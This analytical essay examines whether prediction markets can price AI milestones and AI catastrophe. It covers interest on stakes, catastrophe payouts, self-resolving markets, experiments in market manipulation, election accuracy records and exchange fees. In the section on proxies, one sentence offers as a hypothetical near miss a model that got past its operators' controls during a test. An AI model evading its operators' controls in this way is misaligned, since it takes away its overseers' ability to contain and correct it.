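Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, but traders' withdrawal seems the more telling result. The simulation included nobody who bought long shots for fun, and Maresca left out cautious traders because they hardly took part in trial runs. When careful traders leave a real market, people with other motives remain and set the price.

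### What the remedies cost

Paying interest on stakes is the obvious remedy. In Maresca's simulation, interest at the safe rate removed about 83% of the error that the long wait had added and brought holdings back up to 62% of wealth, but the gap between the best offers to buy and sell stayed nearly as wide.

In early December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.50% a year on cash and open positions. The rate can change at any time, and only US customers with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. The scheme started at 4.05% in October 2024, when Kalshi announced it in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. Interest depends on a position's market value, so most of it goes to the more expensive side, whose buyers are more discouraged by long waits. At a YES price of 20 cents, a NO share earns 2.8 cents a year and a YES share earns 0.7 cents.

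Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on 13 listed events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. None concerned AI. The company funded the payments from its own treasury and reserved the right to cap them.

Interest helps less when traders can earn more elsewhere. If stakes paid 3.5% a year, a trader certain of NO who could earn 4% elsewhere would bet against a five-year YES contract only if its price were above 2.4%. For a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere, the price would have to be above 26%. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but Page and Clemen still found the long-horizon bias there. They suggest that skilled traders expect to earn more by reusing their money in a series of short contracts.

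Paying interest also exposes a sponsor to a cost with no fixed limit. Each pair of YES and NO shares locks up $1, so paying 4% a year on 100,000 pairs for five years costs about $20,000, and the cost rises as the market becomes more popular. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, the sponsor's worst loss is fixed in advance. Paying interest on only a few contracts may also make prices in the others less accurate. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader who holds both YES and NO in a rewarded market collects the reward with little risk, and may then demand a higher return before correcting a price in an unrewarded one. They did not find clear evidence of this in recent data.

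Loans against positions would let a trader take most of the money back out, but they are risky for the lender because AI news arrives suddenly. Suppose NO trades at 90 cents, the lender advances 80, and each year there is a 3% chance of an announcement that makes NO worthless before the lender can sell. The lender then needs about 3 points of interest above the ordinary rate to break even. A loan at 7% wouldn't help a trader who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account at 4%. It may help one who expects to earn 15%, but borrowers would face forced sales whenever the market moved against them.

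Another approach is to hold the stakes in something that earns a return. Gebele and Matthes recommend a digital token that keeps a stable unit of account while interest accrues. Traders then depend on the token's issuer as well as on the exchange, and they benefit only if the issuer passes the interest on. In *Polymarket Unveils Collateral Token to Replace Bridged USDC*, yyctrader reported that Polymarket's new settlement token is backed one for one by the dollar token USDC, which by itself guarantees holders no interest.

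Stakes held in a share fund could earn more, but the value of the payout would then differ between futures. If an AI milestone has a 30% chance and its arrival would double the fund's value, a trader who cares only about expected dollars would pay 46% for YES, because YES pays out in fund units that would then be worth twice as much.

On some Polymarket questions with several exclusive outcomes, traders can free most of their money before the question resolves. A trader who holds NO on two outcomes of a three-way question can convert the pair into $1 plus YES on the third. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices in such markets were closer to $1, and more so with more outcomes. But the conversion only spreads the distortion across the outcomes. If a question on which of eight companies will lead a benchmark in five years has one certain winner, then at a 4% annual rate the winner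 still trades at about 82 cents, and the other seven share the remaining 18, or about 2.5 cents each.

A long contract could be replaced by a chain of one-year contracts, each paying the price of the next when it ends, and so on until the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* proposes a market on another market's later price, though to solve a different problem with conditional markets. The chain doesn't remove the discount, which accumulates with each contract. In the last year, someone certain of NO tolerates a YES price of 3.8%. A year earlier the contract pays that 3.8 cents, so the same trader tolerates 7.5%, and after five steps the figure is 17.8% again. A chain avoids this only if each contract settles on something other than a price, such as that year's score on a test, but then it no longer covers the original question. Each contract also needs its own subsidy and gives manipulators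 another price to target.

### Why a catastrophe has no useful price

Paying interest doesn't help if the holder of a contract can't collect on it. Let k be the value of a dollar received in the disaster relative to a dollar in ordinary times, after allowing for the chance that the exchange never pays. Ignoring the wait, a trader who cares only about expected value and thinks the disaster has probability q will pay up to qk/(qk + 1 − q) for YES.

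| Value of a dollar after the disaster (k) | Price if the trader's estimate is 10% | Price if the trader's estimate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (money is scarce but the exchange pays) | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 (nobody left to collect) | 0% | 0% |

The top row describes something like a long power failure, after which a payout works as insurance, so the price overstates the risk. The lower rows describe disasters that close banks, courts or the exchange. People who read the price don't know which k the traders had in mind.

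The price in the last row carries no information. A NO share on human extinction pays out in every future where its owner can spend money, so a trader who puts extinction at 50% values it the same as one who thinks extinction is impossible. With a five-year wait and 4% annual interest, neither will pay more than 82 cents for NO, and neither will pay anything for YES. The YES price can be anywhere from 0 to 18 cents, depending on who is buying for other reasons.

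Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still bet if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic could give a worried person $100 today in return for $150 in five years if the world still exists. An ordinary five-year loan of $100 at 4% would cost $121.67 to repay, so the deal suits a borrower who puts the chance of survival below about 81% and spends the money in the meantime. The sceptic has to trust the borrower to repay, which limits such bets to people who know each other or can post security, and posting security locks up the money that the borrower wanted to spend.

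### Proxies and what they miss

A sponsor can instead ask about smaller events that settle normally, such as the number of AI incidents that a named public database will record next year. That count rises with the number of people using AI, press attention and the diligence of the database's staff, so it can climb even as each system becomes safer. Thousands of minor incidents are also weak evidence about the rare large one.

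Near misses, such as a model that got past its operators' controls in a test before anyone caught it, are closer to the danger. But counting them depends on disclosure by the lab concerned, and a lab employee holding NO shares would profit if the lab didn't disclose one. Even an accurate forecast of near misses doesn't give the chance of a disaster unless we also know what fraction of them become disasters, which the market doesn't tell us. If traders expect ten near misses, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9% if one in 200 becomes a disaster and 0.5% if one in 2,000 does, and nobody has the data to choose between those ratios.

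Long-term interest rates avoid the payout problem because people reveal their expectations through what they save and borrow today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue this in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In the textbook formula, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience, plus the yearly chance that they won't live to spend their savings, plus a multiple of expected growth in consumption. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and a multiple of one, the rate is 3%. Adding a 3% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 6%, while an AI boom with 10% growth would instead raise it to 11%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore treat low long-term rates as evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

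The argument has the advantage of drawing on a market vastly larger than any prediction market, but the good and bad outcomes both push interest rates up, so rates can't show which one investors expect. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, so no one could pick out the tenth of a point that a yearly risk of 0.1% would add. A severe disaster that people expect to survive may even lower rates, because it gives them a reason to save. Above all, low rates are evidence about AI risk only if large investors have thought about that risk and acted on it.

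### Markets that settle on a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that settles without anyone checking whether the event happened. Forecasters report in turn, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. All but a few are then paid according to how closely their forecasts match the final one. The market can settle within days, which avoids both the long wait and the problem of collecting payment after a disaster.

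If the final forecast is f, a report of r scores f ln r + (1 − f) ln(1 − r). A forecaster does best by reporting the average value they expect for f. Suppose the evidence so far points to 30%. A later forecaster with that evidence and more may give a higher or lower estimate, but the average of those possible estimates is still 30%, so the current forecaster does best by honestly reporting 30%. Because the closing time is random, forecasters can't tell in advance whether theirs will be the final forecast.

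The method works only if the final forecaster is better informed and honest, and everyone else expects this. Suppose forecasters expect the last report to be 5% because that is the respectable answer. Someone who honestly reports 30% would then expect to score 0.2 points lower than someone who reports 5%, or $20 less if the sponsor pays $100 per point. Forecasters who expect the others to report 5% will therefore do the same, and no outcome will ever arrive to show that they were wrong.

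*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, classes this scheme as a sequential form of peer prediction, in which people earn money for agreeing with others in a carefully chosen way, and considers "market" a misnomer. It is even more doubtful about settling an ordinary market on its own last price, and describes such a market as a bubble with no underlying value. The review mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. Its organisers settled it on final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their payments, so the market's accuracy is no evidence for the method.

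AI catastrophe is a difficult case for the design because most of the relevant evidence is public. Forecasters differ mainly in how they interpret the same papers and incidents, so a later forecaster may have a different opinion from an earlier one without knowing anything more. The design is better suited to questions inside a lab, where staff hold separate test results on something nobody will ever check directly, such as whether a model the lab decided not to release would have been safe.

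## Experiments that tried to push prices off course

Most prediction market theory assumes that people trade to make money, but manipulators care more about the price itself and may accept a loss to move it. Economists have argued about whether manipulation works, and several have tried it with real money.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, concluded that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They started from a standard model of financial markets by the economist Albert Kyle, in which one trader knows what a contract is worth and "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the contract's worth given that total. The informed trader's orders are hidden among those of the noise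 traders, so more noise lets that trader earn more.

Hanson and Oprea modeled a market in which one trader wants to make money but also wants the price to be near a target that the others don't know. They found that the average target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects a lab to buy 3,000 shares to look good, the market maker allows for those shares, and the lab moves the price only if it buys more or fewer. They also found that a less predictable target can make the price more accurate on average. The manipulator's trades add noise, which makes informed trading more profitable, so more people become informed.

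A simplified version that treats the manipulator as extra noise shows the size of the effect. Suppose that research would typically change the estimated value of a contract by 20 cents (one standard deviation), that it costs each trader $90, and that noise trading has a standard deviation of z shares. If N traders do the research, each expects to earn $0.20 × z / (√N × (N + 1)) before subtracting that cost, and the price leaves 1/(N + 1) of the original variance unexplained.

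| Noise trading (z) | Traders who find research worthwhile | Earnings of each before the $90 | Typical error left in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 1 | $100 | 14.1 cents |
| 2,000 shares | 2 | $94 | 11.5 cents |
| 4,000 shares | 3 | $115 | 10.0 cents |

All of the improvement comes from the additional researchers. If only one person can ever know the answer, doubling the noise leaves the price just as accurate, because that person doubles their trades. If a small budget or fear of their employer keeps them from trading more, doubling the noise cuts the share of the variance that the price removes from 50% to 20%. A release date that only a lab's staff know is much closer to this case than to the situation in the table.

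In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers the writer Matt Yglasias, who feared that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money to distort a market on climate change. Hanson grants that any particular purchase may raise the price, since other traders can't tell whether the buyer knows something. But he claims that the possibility of manipulation attracts enough informed traders to make prices more accurate on average. In the table's second row, a lab that bought 2,000 more shares than people expected would raise the price by about 9 cents, and one that bought 2,000 fewer would lower it by the same amount. These errors cancel out, but that doesn't help an official who reads the price on a single day.

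Hanson calls the result a reasonable presumption that "isn't an absolute guarantee". The result requires other traders to know that manipulators may be present, to guess correctly which way they usually push prices, and to have the money to trade against them.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory test published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had people trade a share that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two wrong amounts and told the other half the second, so the traders together had enough information to identify the right one. In some markets they also gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, and the manipulators failed to push prices off course.

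In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could not trade and had to guess a share's value from the market. The share was worth 0 or 100, and each trader had a hint that was right two times in three. The manipulators shared a target value and earned more when more observers guessed it. They tried to move prices, but the observers guessed as accurately as they did in markets without manipulators.

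Deck, Lin and Porter suspected that these manipulators had been too weak, because they bore their own trading losses and each could leave the costly trades to the others. Their experiment, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011, published in a journal in 2013), kept the same kind of share and hint but deliberately favoured the manipulator. Eight traders had 300 units of money each. The manipulator had 1,200, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the true outcome. Only one manipulator was active at a time, and the manipulator's pay did not depend on trading profits or losses.

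The manipulator's pay depended entirely on the forecasters, who watched the market without trading and divided 100 units between the two outcomes. If the forecasters put everything on the wrong outcome, the manipulator earned $12.50 for a three-minute period. Participants earned an average of about $33 for a whole day.

This manipulation worked. Without a manipulator, the average price in each period had a correlation of 0.69 with the probability that all the hints together implied. The correlation was 0.59 when traders had more cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters who were new to the experiment did worse than chance, and their bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth. The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods they were active in, although they had no reason to care about it. Losses may therefore deter manipulators less than theorists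 assume.

Even without a manipulator, prices in these markets averaged 60.5 when the share turned out to be worthless and 70.7 when it paid 100, so manipulators had little information to destroy. Deck and colleagues also ran only one session of each kind, and they chose their manipulators from the better traders in earlier sessions and had them trade against beginners.

Still, differences in money and freedom from losses may help explain the contrast with 2006, and traders' knowledge of the manipulators' aim probably mattered as well. In 2006 everyone knew that the manipulators wanted a higher price, so the other traders could allow for that. Deck and colleagues' manipulators earned money by misleading forecasters about an outcome that only the manipulators knew, and their trades followed no obvious pattern, so the other traders had no predictable push to discount. In the last four periods,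 two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat. The eight honest traders could not buy a second hint or bring in another trader, so the extra research that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on could not happen. A public market is open to newcomers, but a small market on an AI benchmark may not attract any, and a lab could easily bring more money to it than everyone else combined.

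Manipulation distorted the order book less than the price. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers to buy and sell. The forecasters who earned the most ignored the price and watched whether offers to buy outnumbered offers to sell. Deck and colleagues wondered whether a more sophisticated manipulator would exploit this habit. That seems likely, since posting an offer and cancelling it costs almost nothing.

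Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, had participants act as managers who could base decisions on market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Racetracks and elections

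In a field experiment reported in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with a similar one at the same odds. The bets moved the odds visibly but drew hardly any other money to the horse, and their net effect was close to zero. However, racegoers have more practice at judging horses than traders have at judging AI milestones. Camerer also cancelled his bets within minutes, whereas a manipulator could hold a position in a five-year AI contract for much longer.

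Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, went further by leaving most of their bets in place. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of the two researchers made 11 rounds of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index determined which candidate to buy. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of the money traded in those markets, and took place late in the evening, when few people were watching and news was hard to check.

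Rhode and Strumpf's trades raised prices by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of the rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The exchange had two kinds of contract on the same election, one that paid $1 if a candidate won the most votes and another that paid according to the candidate's share of them. When Rhode and Strumpf pushed the price of only one kind, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not think the trades reflected news about the election. The experiment had only 11 rounds, though, too few to detect a small lasting effect.

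They also studied suspected attacks by other people. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within minutes the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The effect of an attack in September took about 45 minutes to wear off. The October sale failed to change the forecast for long, but it used only about $20,000 and was covered in *Time* and the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A campaigner who wants a headline about AI risk could likewise decide that the publicity from briefly moving a price is worth the money.

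New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944 provides a longer record. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers carried accusations of deliberate manipulation on about 2% of the days for which Rhode and Strumpf have odds. Around these accusations, presidential odds moved and then returned to their earlier range within days. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the odds took longer to recover from alleged pushes in favour of Democrats and were still above their earlier range five days later. The accusations are poor evidence that anyone was manipulating the odds, but the slower recovery in smaller races fits the later experiments.

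### Small pushes on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on the play-money site Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. Their 817 markets each had at least ten traders, had been open for at least a week, and were due to settle by the end of 2025. AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first they bought YES until the price rose five points, in the second they bought NO until it fell five points, and they left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

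Random assignment solves the main problem with the historical cases, which is that nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. Without the experimenters' trades, the two groups of markets they pushed should have had the same average price, so any remaining gap is the effect of those trades.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the YES and NO groups | Share of the original gap that had closed |
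|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points, which is wide but clearly above zero. Some markets had settled by then, and the gap among the rest was 5.9 points.

A push to a price on Manifold can last even though the site's prices are well calibrated, users could turn winnings into charitable donations, and automated programs search for mispriced contracts. Rasooly and Rozzi's model explains why. Each trader has a fixed estimate of the probability and dislikes risk, so after a push upwards each buys a little more NO and then stops, while the manipulator keeps the YES shares. In a simulation with 11 traders, the price went only 40% of the way back, however long they waited. With 61 traders, it went 82% of the way. When traders also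 revised their estimates towards the market price, less of the push wore off, and when they adopted the price as their own estimate, none of it did.

The reward for correcting a small error is also tiny. Suppose an automated market maker uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, and the right price is 50%. Someone who pushes the price to 55% gives other traders an expected profit of 50 cents, while a push to 80% gives them $22.31. The reward grows roughly with the square of the error. Manifold's formula behaves almost the same way near 50%, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move five points. In a market that stood at 50%, a trader who fully reversed the researchers' push could expect to gain at most about ten cents. By contrast, anyone who noticed the 44-point fall on TradeSports had a lot to gain.

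### What resisted better

The one-week results varied with the kind of market:

| Feature of the market | Gap closed within a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Number of comments above the median | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading volume above the median | 31% | 19% |

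Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences for Metaculus, comments and the number of traders are significant only at the 10% level, and the difference for total volume is not significant even at 10%. Only about 76 of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so a question that appears on Metaculus may resist manipulation because it is clearer or more famous.

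But the model predicts this pattern. An outside forecast gives traders a reason to think the price is wrong rather than wonder what the buyer knew. More traders helped at every level that Rasooly and Rozzi examined, but never eliminated the effect. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56, only 37% of the gap closed in a week.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether the result depended on play money by repeating the experiment when Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They pushed 110 markets up or down by four points between December 2024 and February 2025, spending $1,729 in total and $175 on the largest trade. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. It closed faster than in the main experiment, but the cash markets were also busier. Among markets with recent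 trading, 43% of the gap closed in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money markets. The experiment ended when Manifold abandoned the currency.

Differences between the markets help explain why the Iowa and Manifold results seem to conflict. The Iowa markets had about a thousand active traders, frequent opinion polls and an election a few months away at most. A typical Manifold market in the experiment had a few dozen traders and no outside forecast. Most markets on AI milestones resemble the Manifold ones. Rasooly and Rozzi think their figures understate the danger of manipulation, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly in one market and vary the size of the trades. They leave open whether arguing for a false price in the comments would also work. They did not test very large pushes, which might look less believable, or very large markets, where correcting a push takes more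 money.

### Large traders in 2012 and 2024

Researchers who try to move a price in an experiment know that their trades carry no information, but outsiders almost never know this about a real trade. In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on Intrade supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost roughly $4 million when Barack Obama won. Romney's price on Intrade had been noticeably higher than on the British exchange Betfair. Rasooly and Rozzi describe the trader's behaviour, which Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined, as an apparent attempt at manipulation. The trader may instead have believed Romney would win, or wanted insurance against an Obama victory.

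In the autumn of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in unexplained bets on Donald Trump had moved Polymarket's price. Many commentators suspected that someone was trying to make Trump look like the winner. Polymarket traced the bets to a French trader with a background in finance and said it had found no sign of manipulation. The trader, who had commissioned private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, told the newspaper that the motive was profit. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions of dollars.

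The results don't show that the 2012 trader was a manipulator or that the 2024 trader wasn't. An honest trader who correctly puts the chance at 50% and buys at 40 cents still loses half the time. A manipulator who happens to push the price towards the eventual winner makes money, and the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment usually did.

Readers also can't infer a trader's motive from a large effect on the price. Rothschild and Sethi note that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money. In Manski's model, the price equals the share of money held by traders who buy YES. Suppose YES costs 30 cents and every YES buyer puts the chance above 65%. If another such buyer arrives with as much money as everyone else combined, the price rises to 65 cents, although no one has lied or learned anything. People who rely on the price should therefore worry about any market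 that one person dominates, even if that person is honest.

Comparing linked contracts can reveal odd prices. The economist Michael Giberson quotes a column by Tim Harford about Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The price of a contract on her winning the presidency had risen while the price of one on her nomination stayed at about 50%, which implied that she had an 80% chance of winning if nominated. Harford suggested that her supporters might be pushing the price up, that a rival might be trying to make her look like a manipulator, or that neither was happening. He concluded that manipulation was almost impossible to prove.

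How someone trades is better evidence of manipulation than how much they trade. A buyer who wants a good price usually buys slowly and tries not to be noticed. The French trader used several accounts, partly because other traders withdrew their offers when they recognised the buyer. The seller on TradeSports in 2004 dumped contracts within minutes, at ever worse prices, which makes little sense for someone who wants to profit from the election result. Fast trading isn't conclusive, though, because an insider who expects an announcement within the hour also has reason to hurry.

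### Protecting a small market on AI

A sponsor can get more traders on each question by asking fewer questions. Sixty people spread over twenty questions may leave each with a handful of regulars, but with only three questions, each would have about as many traders as the busiest quarter of Rasooly and Rozzi's markets. The sponsor should publish the number of traders and the largest trader's share of the open positions beside the price. To calculate either figure, the exchange must know which accounts belong to the same person, since one person can trade through several, as the French trader did.

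More liquidity makes a push more expensive and correcting it more profitable. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who undoes a push from 50% to 55% earns an expected $50 when the liquidity parameter b is 10,000, compared with 50 cents when b is 100, but the sponsor could lose up to $6,931 at the higher setting. The trader must also put up $953 instead of $9.53, so the expected return is about 5% at any level of liquidity. If savings pay 4% a year, the correction isn't worthwhile on a contract that settles more than about 16 months later. Extra liquidity therefore protects a contract on next quarter's release much better than one on AI in 2032, where a small push may last until the settlement date comes closer.

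Readers can also protect themselves by using an average of prices instead of the latest one. If the price is 44 points below its true value for an hour, a week's average falls by about a quarter of a point. Averaging helps much less against pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's, because most of the distortion remained a week later.

An independent forecast is probably the easiest protection to add, since a sponsor can display one beside the price without attracting any new traders. The people or programs making the forecast must not use the market price as an input, or a manipulator will move both numbers at once. The sponsor should also keep the forecasters separate from the traders, so that nobody can profit by moving the forecast. A ten-point gap between the forecast and the price would then be a reason to look at who has been trading, but not to discard the price, because an honest trader with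 better information, as the French trader claimed to be, would open the same gap.

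## Price records: accuracy, fees and limits on stakes

Elections are the main subject on which market prices can be compared with an independent forecast over decades, because pollsters publish new figures throughout each campaign. The longest modern record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988. Their vote-share contracts pay according to a candidate's share of the vote. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compares 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the prices of these contracts at the time of each poll. The market was closer to the final two-party vote split 74% of the time, and it beat the polls in all five elections when the vote was more than 100 days away.

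Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, objected that a poll records how people would vote today, while a price forecasts how they will vote on election day. Early leads usually shrink. If 16-point leads in July have typically halved by November, the sensible forecast from a July poll showing such a lead is eight points. Polls adjusted this way predicted vote shares better than the Iowa prices did. They also gave better probabilities of victory than the Iowa contracts on the winner, because traders expected more change during campaigns than occurred.

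Both analyses rest on only five elections. Hundreds of polls before the same vote share one outcome, so the 964 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 964 independent ones would be. Rothschild (2009) used the 2008 state races and corrected both the polls and the Intrade prices for their known biases. After these corrections, prices were more accurate than polls early in the campaign and in races whose result was in doubt.

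Erikson and Wlezien (2012) later studied election betting from before scientific polls existed. Prices then predicted results nearly as well as polls have since, but once polls were available, prices added nothing to them. So a market may be most useful where no public forecast is readily available, which is true of many AI questions. The early bettors had an easier task than AI bettors in one respect, though, because elections have known dates and hardly anyone disputes what the question meant.

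### Three exchanges in 2024

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. They reported that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange with low stake limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three.

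This measure in effect counts how often the price was on the right side of 50 cents, which is a poor test of whether the price was a good probability. If every contract on an exchange stood at 67 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, about 67% of them would come out right. The measure also depends on which questions an exchange lists. A question on the winning margin with ten ranges, each at 10 cents, produces nine "correct" markets out of ten whatever happens. An exchange that lists many safe seats will look better than one that lists close races. Donald Trump won all seven of the closest states, so contracts on those states were right or wrong largely together.

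The ranking is therefore weak evidence that PredictIt's rules work better than Polymarket's. A fairer test would compare Brier scores on questions that all three exchanges listed, using prices from the same times.

Clinton and Huang also found, regardless of the measure, that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and that opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the last two weeks before the vote. At most one of two different prices can be the right probability. Traders left these gaps open in the busiest political market in history, so they will probably leave larger ones in a market on a benchmark score.

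### What unlikely outcomes have cost their buyers

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices became more accurate as settlement approached, but they showed a strong favourite-longshot bias, and people who bought at less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Takers lost about 32% on average and makers about 10%.

Both sides can show an average loss even before the exchange takes its fee, because these averages are taken over percentage returns rather than dollars. If a 5-cent contract pays off 2% of the time, the YES buyers lose 60% of a small stake and the NO buyers gain about 3% of a large one, so the plain average of the two percentages is well below zero.

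The choice of average matters even more in the largest study of Polymarket. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It calculates what each purchase would have earned before fees if held to settlement, then averages the results for purchases below 10 cents in three ways. The last column below converts each average into the chance that a 5-cent contract would pay out if its buyers made the same percentage gain or loss.

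| Record | Return to buyers below 10 cents | Chance implied by a 5-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues | −60% or worse | 2% or less |
| Polymarket, counting every dollar equally | −19.3% | 4.0% |
| Polymarket, counting every contract equally | −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Polymarket, counting every event equally | +4.1% | 5.2% |

An "event" here is a group of related contracts, such as all the candidates for one office. Averaging returns by event instead of by contract can reverse the result. If buyers of unlikely outcomes lose 20% on an event with 20 contracts and gain 30% on each of two events with one contract, their average return is a 15.5% loss across the 22 contracts but a 13.3% gain across the three events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found this pattern in the data, where events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on unlikely outcomes, as did the events that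 attracted the most money.

The loss of 19.3% is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. A few unlikely events that attracted heavy betting can greatly change the total. The gains on favourites were smaller but steadier, with purchases at 90 cents or more earning 0.83% when every dollar counted equally.

For AI contracts, the form of the question is a clue to which average applies. "Which company will have the top model in June?" has many unlikely answers, like the events on which buyers did badly. "Will this lab release its model by June?" is a single yes-or-no question, and there is weaker evidence that a low price on it is too high.

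Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses among both experienced and inexperienced accounts, among both makers and takers, and in markets without reported fees. Accounts in the top tenth for past purchases of unlikely outcomes made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, but their returns were about the same as other buyers'. So the bias does not come from a fixed group of unusually poor bettors whom an exchange could discourage.

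### How little the records cover AI

None of these studies isolates AI contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe come closest, with a technology category of 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events, which drew $260 million, or 1.1% of the money in the sample. In politics and cryptocurrency, buyers of unlikely outcomes lost money whether each contract or each dollar counted equally, but in technology the returns depended on the weighting. In sports, the largest category by money, buyers of unlikely outcomes made a profit.

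Le put 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts, including those on technology launches, into a group called "Other" and left that group out of the comparison between exchanges. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in calibration between subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise. Anyone who applies the correction for politics to AI is therefore guessing both that AI resembles politics and how large the political bias is.

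A separate test of price accuracy for AI markets would need far more settled questions than exist. Distinguishing a true frequency of 4% from a price of 5% with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly 1,900 independent events at that price. The Polymarket data contain only slightly more than half that many technology events across all prices.

### What a trade costs

Fees affect accuracy because a trader corrects a price only if the correction earns more than it costs. On its main exchange, Polymarket charges nothing to makers and charges takers

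fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

where C is the number of shares and p is the price in dollars. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50 cents and shrinks towards zero at either end. Kalshi explained the same formula in a filing with the CFTC: the fee is a percentage of expected earnings, which are the most a buyer can gain (1 − p) multiplied by the chance of gaining it (p).

Since 20 November 2026, Polymarket's fee rate has been 0.05 for technology, finance, sports, elections and anything it hasn't classified. The rate is 0.01 for economics, culture, weather and the rest of politics, and zero for geopolitics. The change raised the rate for technology from 0.04 and cut it for most cryptocurrency contracts from 0.07 to 0.01. The fee for buying 100 shares at 50 cents on an AI question is therefore $1.25 if the exchange files the question under technology and 25 cents if it files it under ordinary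 politics, as it might for a bill on AI safety.

Kalshi's filing sets a fee rate of 0.07 and rounds the fee up to the next cent. River Markets, a company that sells trading tools, still listed that rate for every subject in August 2026, along with a rate of 0.0175 for makers. Some brokers instead add a flat charge per share. InGame (2026), a news site on the betting industry, lists Robinhood's as 2 cents.

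| Who pays | 100 shares at 50 cents | 100 shares at 5 cents | Share of the stake at 50 cents | Share of the stake at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket taker, technology | $1.25 | $0.24 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Polymarket taker, technology, before 20 November | $1.00 | $0.19 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Kalshi taker | $1.75 | $0.34 | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Kalshi maker | $0.44 | $0.09 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Robinhood customer | $2.00 | $2.00 | 4.0% | 40% |

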